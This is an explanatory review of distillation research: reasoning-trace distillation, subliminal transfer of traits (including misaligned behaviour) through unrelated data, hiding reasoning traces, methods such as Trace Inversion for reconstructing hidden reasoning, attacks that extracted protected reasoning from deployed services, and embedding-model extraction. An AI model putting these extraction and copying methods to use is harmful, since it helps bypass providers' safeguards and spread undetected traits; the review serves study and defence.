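In 2023, student models trained mostly on finished replies. A reply of "42" to a mathematics problem gives only the teacher's answer, while a reasoning trace also includes the steps. By early 2025, some developers were publishing models whose traces anyone could read, so students could train on the steps as well as the answers.

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, skipping the usual earlier step of fine-tuning the pre-trained model on example answers. It rewarded only correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then built R1 with further stages of training that made the traces easier to read, and distilled it into smaller models. According to *AraReasoner*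 (2025), the versions built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained them only by supervised learning, using the text loss on examples written by the teacher.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base directly with reinforcement learning and reported that the distilled version of the same base did better. This may be because a student trained with reinforcement learning learns nothing from a hard question when all 16 of its answers are wrong, since they earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. A teacher's trace supplies a solution that the student might never have found. Reinforcement learning is still necessary, because R1 needed it to become a good teacher.

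Two projects soon showed that far fewer traces could produce a large gain. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. They also tested "budget forcing", which controls how long the student reasons. To lengthen a trace, the software stops the student from finishing and appends the word "Wait". In their example, the student first counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the word after the added "Wait" and finds three.

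The table shows their comparison with other models, in per cent. MATH500 consists of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond of doctoral-level science questions.

| Model | Training examples with reasoning | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | not stated | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
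| Bespoke-32B, distilled from R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's 32B distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1 | far more than 800,000 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems. s1 solved 15 without budget forcing and 17 with it, while its base model solved 8. The seven-problem gain without budget forcing is unlikely to be due to chance, since s1 also improved on the two larger tests. The effect of budget forcing is less certain. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that the apparent link between longer reasoning and better answers came largely from cutting traces short, which makes a model worse. Models trained by reinforcement learning can exceed their earlier best performance when they reason for longer. A student may therefore copy the appearance of long reasoning without gaining the same benefit.

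The second project, *LIMO* (2025), reported 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on the MATH benchmark from 817 selected examples.

### New skill, latent skill or copied form

A student might do better after this training because it learned a new skill. Or its base model might already have had the skill, and the examples only taught the student to use it. The form of the traces might also help, whatever their content.

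The small number of examples suggests that the student already had latent skill, since 1,000 worked problems seem too few to teach competition mathematics to a model that had none. *LIMO* proposes that a few good examples suffice when pre-training has already supplied the knowledge, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the 1,000-example result the same way. The s1 team's data also supports this view. Its automated grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers correct, so the student can't have relied mainly on memorising right answers. Training on all 59,000 available examples brought no substantial further gain.

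However, the base model can't readily show a latent skill. Muennighoff and colleagues let the base model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still scored below s1. The base model may have found some correct answers too rarely for them to be the most common. The latent-skill account also can't easily explain why DeepSeek's distilled model scored 16 points higher on AIME than s1, unless s1's small dataset failed to bring out all of the base model's skill. DeepSeek's teacher, R1, was also stronger than s1's teacher, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored 60.0. The table can't show how much of the gap came from the teacher and how much from having 800 times as many examples.

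The form of the traces may also matter. Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe a 2025 study in which Lippmann and Yang wrote a synthetic dataset that framed every response in the same systematic way. A student trained on it did better than one trained on the original, which contained complex reasoning from a stronger model.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) compared two sets of reasoning traces for the same answers. One student trained on 5,000 of Claude Fable 5's coding answers with their original traces. Another trained on the same questions and answers, but with new traces that a separate generator wrote in the style of the student's own model family. The second student scored 68.3% on one coding benchmark and 59.5% on another, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% for the first. Wang ran each condition only once, and the first student's score on one benchmark swung by more than 30 points during training, so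 the second student's advantage may be due to chance. Wang also promotes a service that sells such traces. Even so, the comparison gives little support to the claim that the teacher's original reasoning was essential.

Form and latent skill are compatible explanations. Training on traces that include checks and restarts makes a student use more computation before it answers, and a capable base may then solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. The style that students copied from ChatGPT in 2023, with its lists and confident tone, had no such effect. Longer reasoning also would not help a student recall a fact that its base never learned. For mathematics and code, the experiments mostly suggest that copied reasoning brings out skill the base already has. None of them shows a student acquiring a skill its base wholly lacked, though the larger R1 datasets may have added something new.

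### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In these experiments the student trained on text about the task it was later tested on. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in 2026.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every completion that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw the instruction about cats. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and collected 100 answers to each.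 In some settings the student named cats much more often than before training.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through the company's fine-tuning service. Teachers also passed on traits through code and reasoning traces. Students could pick up misaligned behaviour this way, even if the training data contained no examples of it. But Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights.

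They gave a mathematical reason for the importance of a shared start. Suppose teacher and student both begin with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss, such as one that rewards liking owls. Call the resulting change in its weights $\Delta_T$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the student's training prompts respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs on those prompts have then shifted by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step to match them under a squared-error loss, its weights change by

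$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$$

where $\eta$ is a positive step size. The two changes have the inner product

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

so the student never moves against the teacher's direction. Since that direction lowers the loss about owls, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, apart from terms that vanish for small steps. Nothing in the argument requires the prompts to mention owls.

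A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows the mechanism. Its score for a number is $a + b$ and its score for "owl" is $a$. The teacher and student start with both weights at zero. Training the teacher to raise its owl score moves $a$ to 0.1, which also raises its number score to 0.1. A student trained to match only the number score moves both weights equally, because they affect that score equally. It ends with $a = b = 0.05$, so its owl score also rises. If the student were a different model whose number score was $b - a$, matching the teacher would move $a$ to −0.05 and lower its owl score.

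*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) emphasises that the theorem covers only a single step near the shared starting point. It doesn't guarantee that the two models will stay aligned over a long training run, and it allows the effect to be tiny or zero. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows that the alignment weakens when the student sees very few outputs compared with the number of features behind them.

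In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether a small network could pick up a teacher's skill from unrelated outputs over many training steps. The teacher had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. After the teacher had learned to read digits, the student was trained only to match the three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% by chance. Its training steps pointed only slightly in the direction that would improve digit recognition, but this slight alignment caused the improvement. When the researchers removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before.

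In this case the student learned a real skill, reading digits, from meaningless outputs. Someone copying a closed model could not do the same, because the student needed the teacher's starting weights and exact scores.

### How far subliminal learning reaches

In language models the effect often depends on details of the training. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix whose rank limits how complex the change can be. In one experiment with a Qwen model, the share of answers that named wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but was 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. At rank 32 it fell to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instruction that had accompanied the training data. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

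Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain the transfer through the model's features. Telling a model to love cats shifts its features by roughly the same vector on every prompt. They found that a student trained on the numbers that model then writes learns a similar shift. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. They also found that a vector from OLMo, an open model from another developer, did not help predict number lists written by Qwen under the same kind of instruction, which would explain why traits don't pass between different models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise attributes the effect to accidental connections in a model's weights. Adding random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared strengthened the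 transfer.

Tang and colleagues have since found transfer between different models. They used mostly small models, including EleutherAI's Pythia with 160 million parameters, and varied the starting weights, the order of the pre-training data, the size and the architecture. They found some transfer in every condition, and it could also occur when they trained all the weights. But transfer was much more common and stronger when teacher and student shared origins. They counted how often a student preferred the target animal more strongly than every student in a control group. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs passed this test, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, 19% passed, and the median gain among those was 0.8 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came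 after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

Part of the signal was simply how often the teacher began a list with each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at those frequencies. These synthetic lists still produced 40–92% of the effect in Pythia, though only 5–36% in OLMo. In their on-policy experiments, where the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, preferences passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But those probabilities included scores for the preferred animal's name, even where the text never mentioned it. When they excluded animal names from a similar loss, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

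A developer who wants to remove such a signal has no easy way to find it. Schrodi and colleagues earlier traced it to "divergence tokens", the points in a text where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that the five most affected tokens in a sequence accounted for about 70% of the measured difference in preference. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that, for most animals and models, removing divergence tokens was the most effective filter it tested. But identifying these tokens requires versions of the teacher with other preferences, which a developer who doesn't know which trait to look for is unlikely to have.

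These results suggest that number lists or other unrelated text would pass on weak traits at most if a copier's student starts from a different base model from the teacher's. A company that distils its own models has more reason for concern, because its teacher and student often share a starting point. The experiments give little basis for predicting how often a more harmful trait would pass, because most of them measured preferences for animals, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the strength of transfer varied considerably between traits.

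### What decides how much transfers

The student's base model strongly affects the result. Training on Gudibande and colleagues' 6,000 factual questions raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 17 to 22, closing 5 of the 14 points between it and ChatGPT. The same data raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, closing 7 of 11 points. In their broad experiments, moving to a larger base improved the benchmark scores, but adding more ChatGPT text did not. They used size as a stand-in for quality, so their results don't show whether a small model with better pre-training would have done as well as a large one.

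Tang and colleagues varied the amount of pre-training while holding model size fixed by using checkpoints of the same model. In their on-policy experiments, fully trained teachers passed almost no preference to a student taken from step 2,000 of 143,000, although students from later checkpoints learned readily from them. A poor result can therefore reflect the student's limits even when the teacher's output contains plenty of information to learn from. However, these experiments concerned preferences, and skills may develop on a different schedule.

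The choice of prompts can matter more than their number. Muennighoff and colleagues selected problems that were difficult, varied and well formatted. When they chose 1,000 problems at random, only for variety or only for long traces, AIME scores were around 30% lower on average. A copier would need more queries than the size of the final dataset suggests, because the team collected Gemini's answers to all 59,000 questions first and used the length of the traces to help choose the final 1,000.

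A small training set also helps mainly with the subjects it covers. Prompts about competition mathematics bring out mathematical skill, and questions about Wikipedia topics improve answers to similar questions, but neither helps much with other subjects. Gudibande and colleagues thought that a weaker base model would need a very large and varied dataset to match ChatGPT broadly, one much closer in scale to pre-training data than to any imitation set of the time.

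## Experiments on hiding the reasoning trace

A student model can gain so much from a thousand reasoning traces that providers have good reason to withhold them and send only the answer, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning. The customer still benefits from the reasoning through the answer, but a copier gets less text to train on.

Hiding the reasoning trace works only if the trace has training value that the visible output lacks. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a trace can reveal information that the final answer leaves out. A finished proof, for example, may omit failed approaches and how the model noticed that they were failing. The defence also assumes that a copier can't produce something equally useful from what remains visible. OpenAI has tested the first assumption, and academic researchers have mostly tested the second.

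### What the exact trace adds

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an internal study of how cybersecurity skills pass from teacher to student. Every student started from the same pretrained model and was trained on a teacher's work on coding and defensive security tasks. Some students were trained on what a customer normally sees: the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool-use record. Others had access to the teacher's exact traces.

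Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reported that, after supervised fine-tuning, the students trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then trained the students further, using what O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, described as lightweight reinforcement learning. After this, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the exact-trace student led only with the largest amount of computation tested, and the student trained on visible outputs did better with less.

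One possible explanation is that students trained on long traces learn to reason at length, which helps only if they have enough computation to finish. Reinforcement learning may also have let the other students discover useful reasoning. We can't tell from the reported results which of these happened. OpenAI thought the results suggested that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities.

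The press accounts give the order in which the students finished but no benchmark scores, so it's hard to judge whether the hidden traces added one percentage point or twenty. OpenAI was also studying its own product, and it reported the results in a post defending its decision to withhold the traces. Outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment, because it requires the traces that OpenAI hides.

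The comparison also used the visible outputs more or less as a customer receives them. A copier could do more work on them first.

### Recovering a trace and writing a substitute

Suppose a teacher answers 408 when asked to multiply 17 by 24. It may have added 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, or subtracted 3 × 24 from 20 × 24. Someone who wants to recover the teacher's real trace can't tell which from the answer alone. But someone who only wants to train a student can write out either method, since both are correct and a student could learn from either. A provider can try to prevent recovery of the real trace by guarding it, but preventing people from writing their own traces in the same way would mean withholding the answer, which the customer is paying for.

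Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, turned this idea into a training method called Trace Inversion. It relies on a surrogate, a model whose traces anyone can read and which can be much weaker than the teacher. The copier puts public questions to the surrogate and records its traces and answers. Another model shortens each trace into something that resembles the provider's summaries. The copier then trains an inversion model to work backwards from a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a summary $b$ to the surrogate's trace $t$. The loss is

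$$L = -\ln I(t \mid x, y, b)$$

where $I$ is the probability that the inversion model gives to that trace. This is the ordinary text loss, added up over the tokens of the trace. A separate version leaves out $b$, for services that return no summary.

Next, the copier sends questions to the real teacher and has the inversion model write a trace for each answer. The student trains on the question followed by the synthetic trace and the teacher's answer.

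The inversion model has an easier task than the teacher because its input includes the final answer and may also include most of the argument. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had to find the number $k$ that makes one combination of two vectors parallel to another. Its visible answer set out the equations and solved them to get −1/3. The synthetic trace expanded this into a long first-person monologue that restated the problem, discussed whether the direction of the vectors matters and checked for other solutions. When visible answers are worked solutions like this one, hiding the trace conceals less of the reasoning than we might expect.

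### How close the synthetic traces came

Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 questions from a public collection covering mathematics, science, programming and logic to train the inversion model, and a separate 10,000 from the same collection to query the teacher. The teachers were DeepSeek's R1, whose real traces they could use for comparison, and GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are hidden. The surrogate was either R1 itself or the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from it. The inversion model started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

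The researchers couldn't read GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning traces, but they could measure their length because the service reports the number of reasoning tokens for billing. The summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens, roughly a quarter as long as the traces. The researchers then designed a prompt to condense the surrogate's traces into text similar in length and style to the summaries.

The next table shows how well the method reproduced R1's traces when the surrogate was the small distilled model. The overlap score is the harmonic mean of the share of synthetic-trace tokens that occur in the real trace and the share of real-trace tokens that occur in the synthetic one.

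| How the trace was written | Average length in tokens | Token overlap with R1's trace (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen with a prompt but no training, summary visible | 979 | 35.4 |
| Trained inversion model, summary visible | 4,972 | 52.8 |
| Trained inversion model, no summary | 5,434 | 49.0 |
| R1's real traces | 6,131 | 100 |

Removing the summary reduced the overlap by less than four points, so withholding summaries as well would not have stopped the attack. Zhang and colleagues think these metrics understate the value of a summary, since it also helps the inversion model get individual steps right.

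An overlap of 53% is still far from recovery, because any two solutions to the same problem share many numbers and words. Qwen reached 35% without any training. On a stricter measure, based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both traces in the same order, the trained model scored 24.8 and the untrained one 17.6. The synthetic traces were about the right length and on the right subject, but their reasoning often differed from that of the originals. Zhang and colleagues use these comparisons only as a diagnostic, and their main test is how well student models learn from the synthetic traces.

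### What students gained from them

The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the benchmarks were MATH500, JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 after training on synthetic traces for GPT-5.4 mini's answers, and 16.4% after training on the same teacher's summaries and answers.

The traces probably helped less than this 36-point gap suggests, because training on short answers can make a model worse at mathematics. In the R1 experiments, Qwen's MATH500 score fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on answers alone. Some of Llama's gap may therefore come from damage done by training on the summaries and answers. The gap still shows that a copier who has only visible outputs can do much better by adding synthetic reasoning to them than by training on them directly.

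Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on synthetic traces for GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 19.7% after training on the small surrogate's own traces. An inversion model wrote the synthetic traces, having learned to do so from the surrogate. Access to the answers and summaries of GPT-5.4 mini, the stronger teacher, is a likely reason for the 12-point difference, but the inversion model may also have written better explanations because it was larger than the surrogate.

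In some cases students learned more from synthetic traces than from real ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because real traces contain dead ends, while synthetic traces usually go straight to the answer. This explanation doesn't fit easily with the idea that students benefit from seeing a teacher check its work and start again. They could both be true if small students benefit from some checking but get little from long detours.

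The latent-skill account of reasoning distillation makes these results less surprising. If traces mainly help a student use skills its base model already has, they need to demonstrate a useful way of working through problems. An invented trace can do that, even though it doesn't record what the teacher really did.

### One reconstructor for many teachers

An inversion model trained on one surrogate may write in that surrogate's style regardless of which model is the teacher. In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to reconstruct any teacher's reasoning trace from only the question and the final response. They collected traces and responses from four families of open models, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen, and had other models invent traces for the same responses. They then trained the reconstructor,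 Qwen3-4B, to prefer the real traces to the invented ones.

They used direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse texts. For a real trace $z^+$ and an invented trace $z^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{R(z^+)}{R_0(z^+)} - \ln\frac{R(z^-)}{R_0(z^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here $R$ is the probability the reconstructor gives to a trace, $R_0$ is the probability it gave before training, $\beta$ is a constant (0.1 in this study) and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. At the start $R$ and $R_0$ are equal, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the real trace by 5 and lowers that of the invented trace by 5, the bracket becomes 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. Plain imitation would show the reconstructor only examples of real traces, while the pairs also show it which of several plausible traces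 belongs with a particular response.

To test whether a final response contains clues about the reasoning behind it, Shen and colleagues had the reconstructor write two traces for the same problem, one from the response of the model they wanted to match and one from a different model's response. They used only cases in which both responses reached the same final answer. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged which reconstruction was closer to the real trace. For the four model families in the reconstructor's training data, it chose the one based on the matching response 57% to 65% of the time, counting ties as half. For MiMo, a family not in the training data, the figure was 61%.

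Since guessing would give 50%, responses seem to carry some information about how a model reasons, but not much. The judge also considered phrasing and notation, so the reconstructor may have learned a teacher's writing style more than its way of solving problems. Shen and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show that the original reasoning was recovered, and that higher student accuracy wouldn't show this either.

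They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on reconstructed traces for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. It scored 8.93 points higher than a student trained on final responses alone on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 6.40 points higher on MATH500 (32 more of the 500 problems). They generated one answer per question in a single run. These gains are smaller than the one Zhang and colleagues reported for Llama, but the student, teacher and training data all differed, so the figures don't show which method is better. When the teacher was an open model, students trained on reconstructed traces often did better than students trained on the real ones.

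Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, do not train a reconstructor. They give an existing model the question and the teacher's answer and ask for a first-person account of the solution, from identifying the task to checking the result. Another model removes remarks that reveal how the text was made. Zhang and colleagues had found that prompting alone produced short traces, so RECAST asks for a longer version whenever a trace is shorter than the answer, though this may only add padding. Wang and colleagues validated the system on a single mathematics problem and report no benchmark gains for student models. They call its output a proxy for the hidden reasoning. The work shows that such a proxy is easy to make but gives no evidence that it is useful for training.

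### Where synthetic traces do worse

A student can do far worse with a poor substitute for the hidden trace than with a good one. The clearest example is *TraceForge*, in which Wang built a generator that writes traces in the style of the student's own model family. The generator first learns the family's reasoning style from 10,000 conversations with an Alibaba Qwen model. It then trains against a critic, a second model that tries to tell its traces from genuine ones. After five rounds, an independent judge gave the generated traces an average probability of 0.68 of being genuine, compared with 0.66 for the real ones. These scores measure resemblance, not whether the reasoning is correct.

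Wang compared the generator with Trace Inversion by having both write traces for the same answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-SOL. Every student in the table started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base and trained on 5,000 examples. The scores are percentages on two benchmarks that test short programs.

| Source of the traces | Source of the answers | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.6 | 52.4 |
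| Wang's generator | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 47.0 | 24.6 |
| Trace Inversion | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.7 | 6.6 |

The Trace Inversion student had reached 22.0% and 42.6% partway through training, then collapsed. Its outputs increasingly looped, repeating sentences or rederiving the same result. According to Wang, the traces it trained on had a generic voice, used numbered steps that Qwen models don't write, and often restated the answer without deriving it.

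Wang's single runs and commercial interest are again reasons to be cautious about the size of the gap. The training prompts also came from coding-agent sessions, some very long, which are quite different from the questions Zhang and colleagues used. But Wang notes that Zhang and colleagues also found weaker results on code, which they linked to mismatches in style and format. The two accounts at least agree on the direction. Wang did not train a student on answers alone, so the table can't show how much the better synthetic traces added beyond GPT-6.1-SOL's answers.

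How a copier asks for a trace can also matter. Shen and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Lee and others in which instructions to justify a given answer could impair distillation. The answer may appear too early in an explanation written to defend it, or the step that was hard to find may be missing. The student needs to learn how to find answers, because it won't be given them for new questions.

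These studies tested synthetic traces mostly on mathematics, science questions and short programs, with students of up to 9 billion parameters. They do not show how well the method works on long tasks in which a model plans, uses tools and revises its plan. A final answer may contain few clues to those decisions, so real traces could have a larger advantage over synthetic ones on such tasks. OpenAI's cybersecurity study came closer to this kind of work, but the comparison it reported was with visible outputs alone, not synthetic traces.

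### What blocking recovery achieves

Hiding the trace also requires stopping customers from obtaining it through the service. Independent researchers have made deployed services reveal protected reasoning, and OpenAI confirmed the problems they reported, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

OpenAI has since trained its models to refuse such attempts, added classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and tightened how its API handles protected reasoning. It tested the changes with automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses. Attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, which had the original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the new ones. OKDiario reported that the success rate for recovering reasoning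 from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reported that the attackers had only black-box access and that the figures combine results from six attacking models.

Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on 1,000 traces. If each attack targets one trace, a copier would need about 1,850 attempts to collect that many at a success rate of 54.0%, and about 500,000 at 0.2%. The extra attempts would cost more and give the provider many more chances to notice. This is a large improvement, though a well-funded copier with many accounts might still attempt it.

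However, the low rate applies only to the attacks OpenAI tried on its own product. It is an average over six automated attackers, so it doesn't show how well the best of them did or what a skilled person might find. Both the model and its safeguards changed between the two measurements, so it is unclear from the figures which change helped most. Anthropic has also reported a 10- to 100-fold fall in the number of reasoning tokens extracted on its platform, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

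OpenAI's test covers only recovery of the real trace. A copier who uses Trace Inversion or a similar method sends ordinary questions and reads ordinary answers, so a classifier looking for leaked reasoning has nothing to detect. In the RECAST work, Wang and colleagues tried three published extraction methods on Claude Sonnet 5.5 through a standard chat interface. None returned any reasoning, although in one case the service had counted 9,949 tokens for the response. They tested each method on only one or two questions, so the result shows that these methods failed on that interface but doesn't rule out that others would work. They could still write their own rationale from the model's answer.

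Blocking recovery therefore makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. The copier has to find or build a reconstructor, and the student may turn out worse if the reconstructed traces don't suit it. The defence does even less against someone who asks the teacher to grade a student's answers, since the grades are part of the visible output.

Hiding the reasoning trace also disadvantages honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an autonomous agent is doing. A trace isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone off course, and a customer who can't read it may not notice until the agent has done damage. A summary or a rewritten trace would give the customer something to read, but no way to check what the provider left out.

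## Experiments that train students on features and embeddings

A provider can sell a model's answers while hiding its reasoning trace, but a company that sells embeddings has to reveal them, because the embedding is both a vector from inside the model and the product. A student model usually learns more from one of these vectors than from a label. Changes that make the vectors less useful for copying often make them less useful to customers too.

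### Matching a teacher's vectors

In 2015, Adriana Romero and colleagues presented FitNets, a method that trains a student to reproduce features from a teacher's middle layer as well as its outputs. The two networks' layers had different sizes, so a small learned layer converted the student's features to the teacher's size. Later methods often use a single matrix for this, called a projection. If $s(x)$ is the student's vector for input $x$, $t(x)$ is the teacher's and $P$ is the projection, the squared-error loss is

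$$L = \lVert P\,s(x) - t(x) \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts $P$ and the student's weights together. Suppose the student has two features and the teacher has three, and $P$ turns the student's vector (1, 2) into (1, 2, 3). If the teacher's vector is (1, 2, 2), the loss is 1.

A cosine loss compares only the directions of the student's and teacher's vectors. If the student's vector were (1, 2, 3) and the teacher's were (2, 4, 6), the squared error would be 14, but the cosine loss would already be at its minimum because the vectors point the same way. Many services scale every embedding to a length of one. The squared error between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the two losses then have the same minimum.

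Contrastive losses also use the other inputs in the training batch. The best known is InfoNCE, which for input $i$ can take the form

$$L_i = -\ln \frac{e^{\cos(s_i,\,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(s_i,\,t_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s_i$ is the student's (projected) vector, $t_j$ is the teacher's vector for input $j$ and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low when the student's vector is much closer to the teacher's vector for the same input than to the teacher's vectors for other inputs. Suppose the cosine is 0.9 for the right input and 0.6 and 0.5 for two others. With $\tau = 0.1$ the loss is 0.07. If the first cosine fell to 0.6, the loss would rise to 0.86.

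### Why a vector can teach more than a label

A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most about 10 bits of information. An embedding of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each has 32,768 bits. Most of those bits give a student little new information, because the numbers vary together and their last digits are of little use, but an embedding still contains much more information about an input than a label does.

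Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, tested whether this helps a copier. They used encoders, which are models that turn an input into an embedding. The encoders were trained on unlabelled images to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same image and different embeddings to different images, a form of self-supervised learning. To measure an encoder's quality, the researchers froze it and trained a single linear layer on its embeddings to classify images.

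In one experiment, researchers copied an encoder trained on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. A copy trained on the encoder's embeddings scored 75.5% on CIFAR10, while a copy trained on labels scored 66.9%. The gap was much larger on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the copies scored 69.6% and 38.1%. Training on labels such as "frog" and "truck" does little to teach a copy features that help with reading digits, whereas embeddings also describe edges and shapes.

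Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, describe another way embeddings save queries. An encoder gives similar vectors to a picture and its cropped or recoloured versions, so a copier can make one query and use the returned embedding as the target for many versions.

### Copying an image encoder

Dziedzic and colleagues' main teacher was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on 1.2 million unlabelled pictures from ImageNet. It returns an embedding of 2,048 numbers for each picture. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of copies trained with InfoNCE on the teacher's embeddings of ImageNet pictures. CIFAR100 has small pictures in 100 classes, STL10 has larger pictures in ten classes, and Fashion-MNIST has small greyscale pictures of clothing.

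| Model | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.3 | 71.5 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 91.9 |
| Copy, 50,000 queries | 65.2 | 35.1 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 88.5 |
| Copy, 100,000 queries | 68.1 | 38.9 | 63.1 | 61.5 | 89.0 |
| Copy, 200,000 queries | 79.0 | 53.4 | 81.2 | 48.3 | 90.5 |
| Copy, 250,000 queries | 80.0 | 57.0 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.2 |

The copy trained on 200,000 queries, a sixth of the number of pictures its teacher had trained on, gained much of the teacher's general ability with pictures but was not equivalent to it. It came within 1.4 points of the teacher on Fashion-MNIST, but was 18 points behind on CIFAR100 and 31 behind on SVHN. Fashion-MNIST is an easy test. Another copy, trained with squared error on 50,000 queries, scored 82.1% on it but only 13.1% on STL10, where guessing gives 10%.

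The copier's choice of loss function and pictures also mattered. At 200,000 queries, a copy trained with squared error scored 47.8% on STL10, while one trained with InfoNCE scored 81.2%. Sending 50,000 CIFAR10 pictures produced a worse copy on all five tests than sending 50,000 pictures from ImageNet, the teacher's own training data.

Dziedzic and colleagues asked whether five existing defences for classifiers would protect an encoder. They found two recurring problems. Some of the defences rely on labels, which encoders don't have, and an encoder's outputs reveal more than a classifier's.

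Prediction poisoning changes a classifier's outputs so that they mislead a copier's training but remain useful to customers. Customers of an embedding service also train models on the outputs, typically small classifiers, so the provider would have to find changes that harm the copier's training without harming theirs. This requires guesses about the copier's model and every customer's task.

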